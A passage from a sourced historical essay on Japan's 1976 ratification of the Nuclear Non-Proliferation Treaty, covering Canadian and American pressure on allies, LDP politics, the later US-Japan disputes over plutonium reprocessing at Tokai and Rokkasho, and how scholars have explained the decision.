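Canada reacted more strongly to the Indian test because India had used a reactor that Canada had supplied. It reviewed its nuclear exports and announced much stricter safeguards in December 1974. By March 1975 the CIA was reporting that Canada would make no nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the NPT.

South Korea faced this policy first. President Park Chung Hee had secretly planned a nuclear weapons capability, and he wanted to buy a CANDU power reactor and a research reactor from Canada. On 19 December 1974 the Canadian cabinet made ratification a precondition of the sale, and on 6 January 1975 Canada's foreign minister stated the condition in a letter to his South Korean counterpart. South Korean ministers agreed on 23 January to recommend acceptance. A month later a Canadian diplomat in Seoul learned confidentially that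 Park had decided to ratify, and South Korea did so on 23 April.

Many scholars credit the United States with South Korea's ratification, because an American senator introduced a resolution on 7 March to hold up a loan for another Korean reactor. As O'Mahoney points out, Park had already decided to ratify by then. In late January the State Department's Zurhellen had told a Canadian diplomat that Washington had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with Seoul. Canada's condition led South Korea to ratify but did not end Park's weapons programme, which continued until December 1976.

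Italy resembles Japan more closely. The 1973 Euratom agreement had removed Italy's main practical obstacle to ratification, but India's test then revived opposition to the treaty, including calls for an Italian bomb. American officials treated Italy more roughly than Japan. The head of Italy's state power company had asked for American help to finance four nuclear power stations. In January 1975 Iklé told an Italian diplomat that if Italy did not ratify, Congress would assert itself and cooperation on nuclear matters and credits would "run the risk of deteriorating". The diplomat complained that everyone was putting pressure on Italy.

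In March the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, said in Rome that Canada would promise only to consider seriously Italy's request to buy natural uranium for its reactors, and only after Italy had ratified the treaty and the safeguards agreement. Italy asked its partners for a waiver that would let the Euratom safeguards take effect without its membership of the NPT, which would have satisfied its other fuel contracts. They refused, and the Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told his ambassador in Tokyo that the Western countries supplying Italy's uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

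Italy, West Germany and the three Benelux countries ratified on 2 May 1975. A few days later, Iklé welcomed them and South Korea as new members in his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. Japan was the only one left of the two holdouts he had named to Ford in February.

No Japanese leader is on record giving an explanation as blunt as Moro's. Canada also supplied uranium to Japan, and some scholars have suggested that Japan feared losing that supply, but O'Mahoney cites no Canadian ultimatum to Tokyo. Still, a rule against deals with countries that had not ratified would have covered new contracts with Japan, and Japanese officials could see what had happened in Seoul and Rome. O'Mahoney thinks the United States was less direct than Canada because it had more at stake in its alliances. The June 1974 study supports this, since it raised concerns about conflicts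 with other American interests and about driving customers away.

### The suppliers meet in London

The suppliers' conference that Kissinger had agreed to explore would worry Japanese companies more than any of the diplomatic messages. In *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé and Lord offered him two formats. One was a quiet meeting of the seven main suppliers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan). The other was a larger, more public conference that included countries such as Italy, Sweden and India. They expected Japan might dislike joining a small group that looked like a cartel, and the State Department's East Asia bureau preferred the larger conference partly for that reason. Kissinger chose the smaller meeting on 7 September 1974.

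O'Mahoney describes the London meeting of November 1975 as the first of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It followed earlier contacts. *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)* (Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott, 1975) describes preparations for an exploratory meeting in London in late April. As a supplier, Japan was helping to tighten the rules for nuclear exports, but those rules might hurt it as a large importer that had not ratified the NPT. Kissinger had written in his September message that ratification would help the United States and Japan carry out their responsibilities as suppliers together.

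The US embassy reported on 4 February 1976 that Japanese businesses saw the talks as one of several signs that suppliers were restricting exports of nuclear materials, equipment and technology. The businesses had become "convinced that future nuclear material supply is related to action on NPT". The head of the atomic energy division at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry told the Americans that companies were "alarmed" at how strict the rules for non-members had become.

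These reports are the clearest evidence that fear about fuel had spread beyond the diplomats. The embassy wanted Japan to ratify, and the Japanese officials may have wanted the same, so both had some reason to stress the alarm. The nuclear industry had already supported ratification since at least August 1974, and Prime Minister Miki had announced his intention to ratify a year before the embassy's report. The London talks cannot explain why he took up the treaty, but they gave the companies a more urgent reason to want the Diet to approve it.

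## 1975 to June 1976: how the government got the treaty through its own party

By the end of 1974 foreign suppliers were giving Japan new reasons to ratify, but in practice the government would not send the treaty to the Diet until the LDP's committees and leaders had agreed. Many of the members who objected cared less about the treaty's articles than about Japan's defence policy, and some wanted a new American promise of protection before they would approve the treaty.

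### The debate in one table

On 30 August 1974 the Japanese Foreign Ministry's United Nations Bureau set out the domestic arguments for and against the treaty in a table, and the officials who compiled it added their own notes in a third column. A condensed version follows.

| Subject | For ratifying | Against | Officials' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World order | Fewer nuclear states means less risk of nuclear war, and disarmament is the right way to end inequality | The treaty fixes American and Soviet superiority for a long time | Article VI requires disarmament talks, and members will review the treaty in May 1975 |
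| Japan's standing | Ends suspicion that Japan will arm itself | Makes Japan's subordination to the United States permanent (mainly the Communists) | None |
| Nuclear weapons | The free hand is an illusion | Japan loses the free hand | Article X allows withdrawal |
| Inspections | Simpler than the existing ones, with better protection for secrets | Secrets will leak and the industry will suffer (Professor Nozawa and others) | The IAEA already safeguards almost all of Japan's material |
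| Fuel and cooperation | Membership helps to secure both (the nuclear industry) | The fuel supply is safe anyway (Nozawa and others) | Washington favours members in technical aid and can end enrichment contracts |
| Japan's conditions of 1970 | All three have moved forward | Progress is unsatisfactory | Arms agreements, better relations with China and the IAEA's agreement in principle |

Almost every note helps the treaty's supporters, although the one on existing safeguards also supports Nozawa's view that the fuel was safe. Whatever doubts the ministry had after the Indian test, the bureau in charge of the treaty was now clearly building a case for it.

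### The January 1975 memorandum

Takeo Miki became prime minister in December 1974, after a financial scandal brought down Tanaka. As foreign minister in 1967 he had discussed the treaty's terms with Foster and Brandt, and within weeks of taking office he announced that he would seek ratification. The ministry wrote its fullest case for the treaty in January 1975. On the first page of the memorandum, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, officials told readers to use the contents for any purpose but not to quote the source. They wrote it to persuade others, so it is better evidence of which arguments they thought would work than of what had persuaded them.

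The ministry began with the three conditions of 1970. On disarmament, it listed the US-Soviet agreements reached since 1969, including the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a temporary limit on offensive missiles, and a November 1974 outline for ceilings on missiles and other delivery systems. These agreements capped or regulated the two arsenals, but none required either country to reduce its offensive nuclear weapons. Opponents could reasonably call that unsatisfactory, but the government had never said how much disarmament it needed to see, so the ministry could count a cap as progress.

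On security, officials cited the easing of tension among the nuclear powers, Japan's new diplomatic relations with China and the continuing alliance with the United States. All of this had happened while Japan was outside the treaty, so it was better evidence that joining was safe than that joining would help. On the third condition, equal treatment in civilian nuclear work, they could cite the IAEA's promise to give Japan the same terms as Euratom. Takeda reads the memorandum as a judgement that all three concerns were already satisfied, but its wording is more careful and describes only progress on each.

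Supporters of the treaty made two arguments to those who wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. First, they argued that the option had no practical value, because the Three Non-Nuclear Principles ruled out building a bomb in the near future, Japan's neighbours would not tolerate one, and an option that nobody expected Japan to use gave it no diplomatic leverage. Second, they argued that Japan would not lose the option entirely, because it could withdraw under Article X in an emergency. The arguments were in tension, since the second treated the option as worth keeping, but they suited different listeners. Conservatives could vote for the treaty without accepting that Japan had renounced the bomb permanently.

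In the first answer, officials also argued against Shimoda's old plan to stay outside the treaty and press the nuclear powers to disarm. They now said that refusing to ratify would make other countries distrust Japan and weaken its demands for disarmament.

Besides the contract clause and the risk to fuel, they wrote that Japan would want future energy cooperation involving advanced technologies that could have military uses, and that this would be hard to obtain unless Japan made its position on nuclear weapons clear by ratifying. The description fits enrichment and reprocessing, though they named neither. They also expected the disadvantages of staying out to grow as Washington tightened its terms for non-members.

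The memorandum's most urgent argument was that Japan had to ratify by May 1975 to take full part in the treaty's first review conference. Japan had claimed credit for the treaty's review conferences.

### What the opponents wanted

The Communists wanted Japan to be less dependent on the United States, while most of the LDP's critics wanted firmer American protection. A stronger American guarantee might therefore satisfy the LDP's critics but strengthen the Communists' case. Miki needed the LDP more, because it held the majority, but its support was shrinking. He later told Ford that its share of the vote had fallen to 46.9 per cent in the 1972 general election and 39.8 per cent in the upper house election of July 1974, according to the State Department's *President's First Meeting with Prime Minister Miki* (1975). He also had rivals in the party and had not yet led it through an election.

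Within the LDP, the strongest resistance came from the Seirankai, a conservative group. Officials from the United Nations Bureau visited its members many times. Takeda, drawing on ministry files, found that the members were mostly angry about other things, such as the limits that the Three Non-Nuclear Principles placed on Japan. The officials never had to explain the treaty in detail and instead talked about nuclear fuel and trust between Japan and the United States. A right-wing activist group raised more specific objections in a "warning letter" it delivered to the ministry in February 1975, complaining of unequal inspections and the continuing American and Soviet build-up.

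Kiichi Arita, who chaired the LDP's commission on national security, was willing to compromise. According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *NPT Issue* (1975), a record of a meeting on 14 April, he said that many members would have liked to drop one of the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, the ban on letting others bring nuclear weapons into Japan. He thought this would stir up the country for no good reason, and proposed keeping all three principles but interpreting them in the spirit of two. He argued that the ban had originally applied only to land and that the government had since stretched it to internal waters.

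His reading would have allowed American ships to bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. The Japan Times reports that Japan was already believed to be permitting this under a secret agreement, so Arita was in effect asking for a rule closer to the practice. He also wanted a stronger National Defense Council and plans for emergencies, and complained that the ministries would not cooperate on them. None of this concerned the NPT. Arita had told Miki that the government should deal with these matters more clearly, and Miki had agreed but asked him not to tell outsiders. It is unclear whether Miki meant the non-nuclear principles, defence planning or both.

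Arita's one point about the treaty itself was that equal inspections with Euratom would mean nothing until Japan had a working inspection system of its own. He wanted scholars who opposed ratification to help build it. His colleague Kitazawa, who chaired the party's foreign affairs commission, thought Japan would lose nothing by joining, because its nuclear industry was far behind West Germany's and needed foreign help.

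Yasuhiro Nakasone's objection was closer to the treaty's substance. As the LDP's secretary-general, he ran the party organisation that would have to deliver the votes. He wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to attack countries without nuclear weapons. Security Council Resolution 255, adopted in June 1968, covered only how Council members would respond to such an attack or the threat of one. Nakasone had raised the problem with Kissinger in November 1974 and received a favourable reply, but nothing followed.

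The ministry's deputy minister, Yoshio Okawara, heard the complaint again on 15 April. According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The NPT Issue (Views of LDP leaders)* (1975), Nakasone said ratification depended on Japan's diplomatic efforts and on what the review conference adopted. He knew that such a promise was awkward for NATO, which had to consider its military balance with the Soviet bloc, but he thought Japan's position differed from West Germany's. Okawara replied that an international resolution had to work for every country, including NATO's members.

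Nakasone's demand closely resembled one the government had made in its 1970 statement. He also wanted more nuclear-weapon-free zones like the one in Latin America, although Japan opposed one in its own region that year.

### Asking Washington to say it again

Officials looked for something to show these critics. In an unfinished paper of 4 February, which Takeda summarises, the United Nations Bureau considered asking the nuclear powers for security commitments. China opposed the NPT and would not help. The Soviet Union might demand a friendship treaty in return, or an end to Japan's alliance with the United States. The United States was the obvious choice, but it had already confirmed its guarantee, and if Japan asked again, people might conclude that it was ratifying under American pressure. The bureau also rejected a ban on nuclear use because it could complicate the American defence of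 Europe. It concluded that Japan should raise the security of non-nuclear states at the review conference.

The government turned to Washington anyway. Miyazawa, the foreign minister, met Kissinger there on 11 April 1975, while South Vietnam was collapsing and America's Asian allies had reason to wonder about its commitments. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Opening Statement regarding the Minister for Foreign Affairs Miyazawa's Visit* (1975) gives the public version of their agreement. Both men recognised that the alliance served the two countries' long-term interests and that American nuclear forces were an important deterrent against attacks on Japan. Kissinger confirmed that the United States would keep its pledge to defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack, and Miyazawa promised in return that Japan would continue to carry out its duties under the security treaty.

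On 14 April, Miyazawa told Arita and the other LDP chairmen that his side had prepared notes for the meeting and that both governments had confirmed the wording, but he wanted to pretend that the whole discussion had been oral.

He also told them that Ford had reaffirmed these points. The American record of his meeting with Ford on 12 April, in the Ford Presidential Library, is much vaguer than the account Japanese officials received. In it, Ford says he is pleased to reaffirm the relationship and glad of the chance to do so publicly, and neither man mentions nuclear weapons or the NPT.

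Arita wanted a joint statement, not only an account of Miyazawa's talks. He had already asked Miki to obtain one based on those talks when Miki visited Washington that summer, and intended to settle the party's position on ratification assuming that Miki would get it. Miki had agreed, and Miyazawa said that he understood.

Arita also asked whether Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify soon. Miyazawa answered that Japan should decide for itself, and that the Americans seemed reluctant to speak out but probably did want it. Etsusaburo Shiina, the LDP's vice-president, had heard that Japanese ratification was a low priority for the United States. Okawara assured him that the Americans wanted it strongly and were holding back to avoid accusations of interference.

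The party then moved quickly. The chairman of its policy council, Matsuno, praised the results of Miyazawa's trip and offered to seek a decision from the General Council on 22 April. The government submitted the treaty to the Diet on 25 April, days before the review conference, but opposition within the LDP pushed it into the next session.

### The review conference

Japanese officials wanted the conference to adopt a resolution on the security of non-nuclear states that would please Nakasone without alarming Washington. Non-aligned countries were proposing a protocol that would ban nuclear use against such states. Japan planned to restrain them because it did not want to upset a nuclear balance that rested on American deterrence, according to the Foreign Ministry's talking points for the April visit, *Foreign Minister Miyazawa-Secretary of State Kissinger* (1975). Japan's draft resolution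 asked the nuclear powers to refrain from the threat or use of weapons of any kind, in accordance with the United Nations Charter, and supported Resolution 255. The head of the disarmament office thought the draft might partly meet Nakasone's request but doubted that Washington would support it.

The conference's final declaration gave the ministry less than that. In July, the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Prime Minister Miki* (1975), a brief for Miki's talks with Ford, called the declaration satisfactory and helpful to ratification. The only specific security result it cited was that the declaration drew attention to the American and British decision to uphold their 1968 assurances. Nakasone had wanted a promise not to attack, but the declaration only recalled the earlier promise to respond to an attack. The government still had a result it could present to the party.

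### The Miki-Ford statement of August 1975

Miki met Ford in Washington on 5 and 6 August. If the Americans asked about ratification, his brief was to express regret about the delay and say that he was determined to succeed in the next session. They seem not to have asked. The treaty does not come up in the American records of the first meeting and the private talk that evening, or in the State Department's *President's Second Meeting with Prime Minister Miki* (1975). The two men talked about Korea, China, oil, American lemons, aid to Egypt and the Japanese terrorists who were holding hostages in Kuala Lumpur.

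In the sixth paragraph of the statement he and Ford issued, the American Presidency Project's *Joint Announcement to the Press Following Discussions With Prime Minister Miki* (1975), Miki expressed his intention to take the steps needed to ratify the treaty "at the earliest possible opportunity". Tanaka's government had refused to give a similar pledge two years before. Miki could give it because the fourth paragraph contained what Arita had asked for. In it, the two leaders recognised the American nuclear deterrent as an important contributor to Japan's security. Ford reassured Miki that the United States would stand by its defence commitment "in the event of armed attack against Japan, whether by nuclear or conventional forces".

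This restated an existing commitment. Johnson had assured Sato of American protection in 1965, the security treaty already obliged the United States to defend Japan, and the wording was nearly identical to Kissinger's in April. The Japanese side knew the commitment was not new. At the April briefing, Okawara had advised describing the talks to outsiders as a reconfirmation that involved no new decisions, and Miki's brief described the main points as already confirmed.

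The announcement was more valuable for being public than for what it promised. Johnson had given his assurance privately, but LDP members could now quote a president's published words on nuclear attack. The leaders also agreed that their officials would consult on joint defence measures. This partly met the wishes of Arita and Kitazawa, and Miki told Ford that there had been too little such consultation. The announcement did not relax the Three Non-Nuclear Principles.

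Japan already had the guarantee and would have kept it without ratifying, so it hardly counts as an inducement. It fits the dependence explanation better. Conservatives who were giving up the option of a Japanese bomb wanted to be sure of American nuclear protection, and only Washington could reassure them. However, the dates limit how much the guarantee can explain. Within two weeks of Miyazawa's return, the party agreed to submit the treaty, which suggests that the April exchange helped. But after the August statement, the Diet did not take up the treaty again until March 1976.

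### The vote and the ratification

When the Diet returned to the treaty, ministry officials lobbied LDP members again, this time in the upper house. Keikichi Masuhara, a former head of the Defense Agency and a sceptic about Japanese inspections, complained that the government and the party leadership were pressing ahead without serious discussion among upper-house members.

The Lockheed affair, a scandal over bribes from the American aircraft manufacturer, dominated Japanese politics that spring, and Takeda notes that the treaty went through while Diet members were occupied with it. The scandal may have made opposition to the treaty harder to organise. By then the opponents had also lost several of their arguments, because the Euratom countries had ratified, the August statement had been published and companies were reporting alarm about nuclear supplies.

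The lower house approved the treaty in April and the upper house on 24 May. According to the State Department's *Ford-Miki Luncheon Conversation* (1976), Miki later told Ford that the vote had been unanimous and that even the Communists had supported it. That would have been a striking reversal for them, and the claim rests on the word of Miki, who was taking credit for the result at the time.

Japan ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976, and in the accompanying statement the government returned to its old demand that the nuclear powers accept inspections too.

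Three weeks later, over lunch at the White House on 30 June, Miki reminded Ford that he had promised ratification the previous August and had kept his word. Now that Japan had joined, he said, he wanted continued American cooperation in nuclear energy, on which Japan would rely more and more. Ford asked whether he had a specific request. Miki said he did not, and was asking for cooperation in general. If the two leaders had struck a private bargain over fuel or reprocessing, this would have been a natural moment to mention it.

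## 1976 to the present: what the reprocessing assurance was worth

When Miki asked Ford for nuclear cooperation in June 1976, he made no specific request. Documents from the time do not support the claim, made in several later accounts, that the United States had already promised to leave Japan's reprocessing alone. Such a promise would be strong evidence for the inducement explanation. Within a year of ratification, however, Washington was trying to stop or alter Japan's first reprocessing plant.

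### Where the story of a promise comes from

Toki writes that Japan would not sign the NPT until the United States had "promised not to interfere". She is quoting a 2004 book chapter by Kurt Campbell and Tsuyoshi Sunohara, published 34 years after Japan signed. Samuels and Schoff describe a similar concession in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* but place it before ratification. They write that Japan had by then received "much greater latitude" in handling and reprocessing fuel, but give no source.

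The two versions are six years apart, and the written rules did not loosen in between, since the 1968 agreement still required a joint decision on reprocessing. *Japan's Plutonium Program* (Kitamura 1996) dates that requirement to a 1972 amendment, which would make the supposed latitude even harder to find.

Japan's 1970 signing statement does not mention a promise on reprocessing. Nor does the Foreign Ministry's memorandum of January 1975, although such a promise would have been one of the best arguments for persuading industry and LDP conservatives. The two governments could have kept it secret, as they did with the minute on Okinawa. If so, Japanese negotiators would probably have raised it privately in 1977, when they needed it.

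During the treaty negotiations, Japan asked for an assurance that the NPT would not cut off its access to fissile material or to any part of the fuel cycle. The closest thing to a promise came in 1968. Kitamura, citing a history by Peter Clausen, writes that the United States guaranteed Japan and West Germany that under Article IV their civilian programmes could extend into areas directly relevant to making weapons. This assurance covered what the treaty allowed, but it did not commit the United States to give up its own rights over fuel it had sold. The United States wrote such a right into its new agreement with Japan that same year.

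American officials had also encouraged the work for years. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission let Japan extract plutonium from a small amount of nuclear waste for research, and in 1969 it signed an agreement to cooperate on breeder reactors. A 1969 Japanese Foreign Ministry policy study, quoted by Samuels and Schoff, recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons while ensuring that Japan "will not be interfered with". Later writers may have turned American encouragement and this Japanese aim into an American promise, though that is a guess.

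### How the American right of consent worked

American conditions applied to uranium enriched in the United States even after it had been used in a Japanese reactor, and to the plutonium that formed in it. Besides the joint decision on reprocessing in Japan, the Japanese needed US approval for each shipment of spent fuel to Britain or France, under a procedure known as MB-10, short for "Material Balance".

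Washington could refuse to let Japan reprocess American-origin fuel without accusing it of breaking any rule, simply by declining to agree that the safeguards were good enough. Article IV of the NPT did not prevent this, because the right to develop nuclear energy does not oblige a supplier to sell uranium without conditions. Japan was free to reprocess fuel that had no American origin, but it had hardly any. Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council staff estimated in 1980 that virtually all the fuel for the Japanese plant was under American control, along with more than half of the fuel that new French and British plants could reprocess. His declassified memorandum is in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018).

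### The dispute over the Tokai plant

American policy turned against reprocessing while Ford was still in office. In October 1976, less than five months after Japan ratified, his administration declared that it no longer saw reprocessing "as a necessary and inevitable step" in using nuclear fuel. Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on the dangers of plutonium, went further in early 1977, deferring commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and telling his officials to seek a worldwide pause in sensitive nuclear technology. Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai was ready for its test run that spring, after fourteen years of preparation and at a cost of $170 million, according to Kitamura.

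The American case rested on a general objection to plants that produced plutonium, rather than on suspicion of Japan. A State Department paper written around the change of administration argued that such plants were not inherently "safeguardable", because no technical system could stop a government from leaving its agreements or terrorists from stealing the plutonium. Joining the NPT could not answer that objection, because the treaty allowed withdrawal.

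On 14 April 1977 two Japanese representatives met Joseph Nye and Lawrence Scheinman of the U.S. State Department over lunch in Washington. One was Ryukichi Imai, the adviser who had reported from the safeguards talks in Vienna. According to the department's record, *Non-Proliferation and Reprocessing in Japan* (1977), Nye and Scheinman hoped not to have to invoke the clause on joint decisions. They said that if Japan asked for a finding on Tokai now, the United States would have "extreme difficulty" making a positive one.

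The Japanese side offered to publicly support Carter's view that plutonium was closely linked to weapons, that it was not yet an economic fuel and that nobody needed to commercialise it soon. In return it wanted recognition that plutonium research should continue, an extra three years' stock of enriched uranium, and help in acquiring its own enrichment capacity. It also proposed that the technology stay with the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan.

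Nye and Scheinman were willing to discuss uranium supplies but called the proposed club of four "frankly discriminatory". Carter could also hardly justify at home forbidding American companies to reprocess American fuel while allowing foreigners to do it without conditions.

Imai's draft understanding, dated the next day, ten months after ratification, is the best evidence against an earlier promise. Its main points, which were to remain secret, included American recognition that Japan had a "perfect right" to develop plutonium technology. In the specific terms that followed, Japan asked the United States to refrain from using its power over reprocessing at Tokai. Imai had worked on the treaty for years and had good reason to cite an earlier commitment if he knew of one, but he appealed only to the political situation in Japan and to "the past nuclear policies of the United States".

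That summer the State Department drew up three ways to let the plant open:

- Japan could run it experimentally, as a test site for IAEA safeguards.
- Japan could reprocess a limited amount of fuel while starting a major experiment in co-processing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium. The mixture could fuel an ordinary reactor but not a weapon.
- Japan could rebuild the plant so that it did nothing except co-processing experiments.

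Carter had suggested rebuilding the plant, which the Japanese disliked because it would delay the opening. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda was calling Japan's nuclear plans a matter of "life and death". The State Department recommended the limited run with an experiment. Carter approved it and sent Gerard Smith, his ambassador for non-proliferation, to Tokyo to settle the details.

Under the compromise of September 1977, Tokai could reprocess 99 tonnes of American-supplied spent fuel. The agreement was to last two years, during which Japan could put off deciding on co-processing. Japan also postponed a plant for turning its plutonium into solid oxide, although it had already paid a West German company $5 million of the $15 million price. It agreed to make no "major moves" towards a second, much larger reprocessing plant while an international study of the fuel cycle was under way.

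Japan had got its plant open even though the president had wanted it redesigned. Kitamura attributes the result to divisions within the Carter administration, Japanese concessions on less important matters and the decision to wait for the international study. None of these depended on Japan's rights under the NPT. Japan's agreement with the United States limited how much fuel it could reprocess, while the treaty set no such limit for its members.

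### The international study and Smith's case for leeway

The study was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), which Carter had proposed to develop ways of using nuclear fuel that did not give countries access to weapons material. Supplier and customer countries met through 1978 and 1979 but did not agree on a ranking of fuel cycles by proliferation risk. They also found no technical means of reducing the risk from reprocessing, and did not all accept the American view that plutonium was uneconomic in ordinary reactors.

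Britain and France wanted to sell reprocessing to foreign customers, and Japan's contracts obliged it to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs of the new European plants. A strict American refusal would therefore have hurt British and French companies as well as Japan. Mike Mansfield, the American ambassador in Tokyo, expected Japan to stay close to the European position to avoid being isolated or disadvantaged.

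Meanwhile Congress had tightened American control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 prohibited the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel without American approval and called for new agreements with existing customers. Mansfield reported that Japan would now have to repeat the "rather embarrassing process" of asking each time it sent fuel to Europe. He foresaw another major confrontation if Washington stopped Japan from bringing home the plutonium it owned in Europe. The embassy thought Japanese protests would go only so far, because Japan depended on American enrichment and reactor components and would not want to risk losing them. Japan had joined the treaty partly to make its supplies more secure, but three or four years later worry about them still restrained its diplomats.

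By 1979 Smith wanted to let Japan reprocess without asking permission each time, and he developed the case in a paper the following spring. He argued that Japan and Western Europe would continue with plutonium whatever Washington did, and that they already regarded the United States as an "unreliable supplier". Obstruction would do "major damage" to relations with Japan while contributing only indirectly to non-proliferation. Tokai was running, so Japan could already produce material for weapons. Smith proposed that Washington approve reprocessing and breeder research for several years at a time and interrupt its approval only after a serious breach.

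Other officials thought he was giving away too much. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, said it was clear what the United States would give up but not what it would get in return. Robert Gallucci, on the State Department's policy planning staff, denied that breeder reactors were inevitable and warned that a single fuel load could hold enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons. Oplinger saw little evidence that the Japanese and European governments cared as much as their nuclear officials did. He predicted that three new plants in Japan and Western Europe would produce several hundred tonnes of surplus plutonium by 2000.

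Some evidence from Tokyo supported the critics. A draft report from Japan's own atomic research institute concluded that Tokai could supply all the plutonium the country's research programmes would need, which made a second plant unnecessary. Atsuhiko Yatabe, the Foreign Ministry's senior official on nuclear energy, told Smith that the second plant "simply had to be pursued", but he was not sure Japan could show a use for all the plutonium.

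The discussion also shows that NPT membership counted for little by itself. When critics complained that Smith's plan discriminated between countries, he replied that the alternatives were to export nothing or to treat "Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany". All four had ratified the NPT. South Korea ratified it in 1975 but has never won the same freedom to reprocess as Japan, and its government still resents this. Membership probably helped make Japan eligible, since one option in 1980 offered long-term approvals only to countries with good non-proliferation records. But Japan's alliance with Washington, the size of its nuclear industry and its already working plant set it apart from other members.

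Carter authorised exploratory talks but noted that he might not want to pursue the proposals, and he lost the election that November. The 99-tonne limit was about to stop work at Tokai. A week before he left office, his administration allowed another 50 tonnes, and Japan promised to make no major moves on the second plant before June 1981.

### Thirty years of consent

Ronald Reagan cared more about the alliance and less about plutonium. Mansfield told the new administration that the American restrictions were a "thorn in the Japanese side", according to the National Security Archive's *US Japan Negotiations over Reprocessing Plutonium Use* (2019). Senator John Glenn opposed making an exception for Japan. On 30 October 1981, the two governments signed a new decision on Tokai (United Nations Treaty Series, *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin*,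 1989). Kitamura writes that the decision lifted the restrictions on how Japan ran the plant.

Japan still lacked a commitment that would outlast a change of president. It got one in a 1987 agreement with the United States, which took effect in July 1988. The United States consented in advance, for thirty years, to Japan's civilian plans for reprocessing and plutonium. In exchange, Japan accepted tighter rules in other areas, including the protection of plutonium shipments.

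The change mattered because the United States still had a strong hold over Japan's plutonium. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* against the agreement estimated that the United States controlled more than 80 per cent of it and would keep control of more than 75 per cent for the rest of the century. The Reagan administration had argued that the agreement would make nuclear trade more stable and predictable, but the project's witness agreed only that it would do so for Japan.

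Lawyers disagreed about whether permission given thirty years in advance counted as consent. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *B-230201* (1988) that the agreement did not meet the legal requirement to guarantee American consent, but Congress let it go ahead.

Japan therefore received its firm assurance twelve years after ratifying the NPT and eighteen after signing it. In 1976 it had only the operating rules of the 1968 agreement and whatever goodwill its ratification had earned. By 1988 it had a working plant, European partners with money at stake and an American president who put relations with Tokyo first.

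The assurance was worth having. In 1993 Bill Clinton set out to limit global plutonium stockpiles but said he would keep existing commitments to Japan and Western Europe. However, the consent did not oblige the United States to help, and in 1994 the country began to phase out technical cooperation on reprocessing and breeder reactors after Greenpeace claimed that the transfers were illegal.

### The agreement, the stockpile and Rokkasho since 2018

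The agreement's thirty-year term ended in July 2018. Neither government asked for a review, so the agreement stayed in force, but either can now end it on six months' notice, according to The Japan Times' *Japan, U.S. extend nuclear pact* (2018). Japan was the only country without nuclear weapons that had such permission to reprocess. *Make US-Japanese Nuclear Cooperation Stable Again* (Gilinsky and Sokolski, 2018) reports that Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, had called the arrangement "unstable" a few weeks before the term ended, and that American officials had just been pressing Tokyo in private to reduce its plutonium. On 31 July, two weeks after the extension, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that Japan would do so.

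Oplinger and Gallucci had been right about the surplus, if not about its exact size. Japan pledged in 1991 to hold no plutonium without a use, and in 1994 it began publishing its stock every year. *Japan's Plutonium Policy* (Katahara 1997) gives 16.1 tonnes at the end of 1995, of which 11.4 were in Europe. By 2017 the total was about 48 tonnes. The Atomic Energy Commission counted about 44.5 tonnes at the end of 2023, with roughly 8.6 in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. This is reactor-grade plutonium, which is less suitable for weapons than the military kind but still usable in them.

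Japan never built the commercial breeder reactors that were supposed to burn the plutonium. The prototype at Monju ran for only 250 days in more than twenty years, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it. The second reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho in northern Japan, has been under construction since 1993. In the mid-1990s it was expected to start around 2001, and in 2017 it was expected to start in 2018. In August 2024 its operator postponed completion again, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

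At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Unless reactors used it at a similar rate, Japan's stock would double in less than six years. The promise to shrink the stockpile therefore limits how much Japan can use the permission it obtained in 1988. The United States can also now threaten to withdraw that permission at six months' notice.

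## 1977 to the present: how scholars have explained the ratification

In 1977, while the Tokai dispute was still going on, John Endicott and Joseph Frankel each published an article on Japan's ratification. These were among the first scholarly explanations of the decision, and both were written without access to secret government files. Most of what they wrote has held up since the archives opened, but one of Frankel's main claims has not. Scholars still disagree about how much American and Canadian pressure mattered.

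### Two articles from 1977

Endicott (1975), *Japan's nuclear option*, covered the political, technical and strategic factors in a possible Japanese bomb. According to O'Mahoney, Endicott's 1977 article on the ratification debate suggested that Japan wanted to protect its access to Canadian uranium. This remains a conjecture, because nobody has found a Canadian demand on Tokyo like those on Seoul and Rome.

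In *Domestic politics of Japan's foreign policy*, Frankel (1977) used the ratification to test whether theories of policy-making based mostly on American practice also applied to Japan. He expected domestic politics to be similar in substance across democracies but very different in form. He found that politics in Tokyo was personal. Miyazawa, the foreign minister, belonged to an LDP faction that had helped bring Miki to power and continued to support him. Late in the process, while fighting for his political survival, Miki invited newly elected members to private dinners and stopped others in the corridors to ask for their support. Some critics wanted to attach qualifications to the ratification itself, and had to be persuaded that international law did not allow this and that their reservations would have to go into a separate statement.

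The Japanese files support Frankel on the party, where many opponents cared more about defence policy than about the treaty.

The San Clemente record, which he could hardly have seen before its release, contradicts his claim that American attitudes were "consistently in favour" of ratification. The mistake affected the whole explanation. An American attitude that never changed could not explain why Japan waited for years and then ratified, so anyone who believed the claim had to look for the cause elsewhere, most obviously inside the LDP. Once the records showed that Washington had changed its advice in 1974, that change became a possible cause too.

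### The American cables

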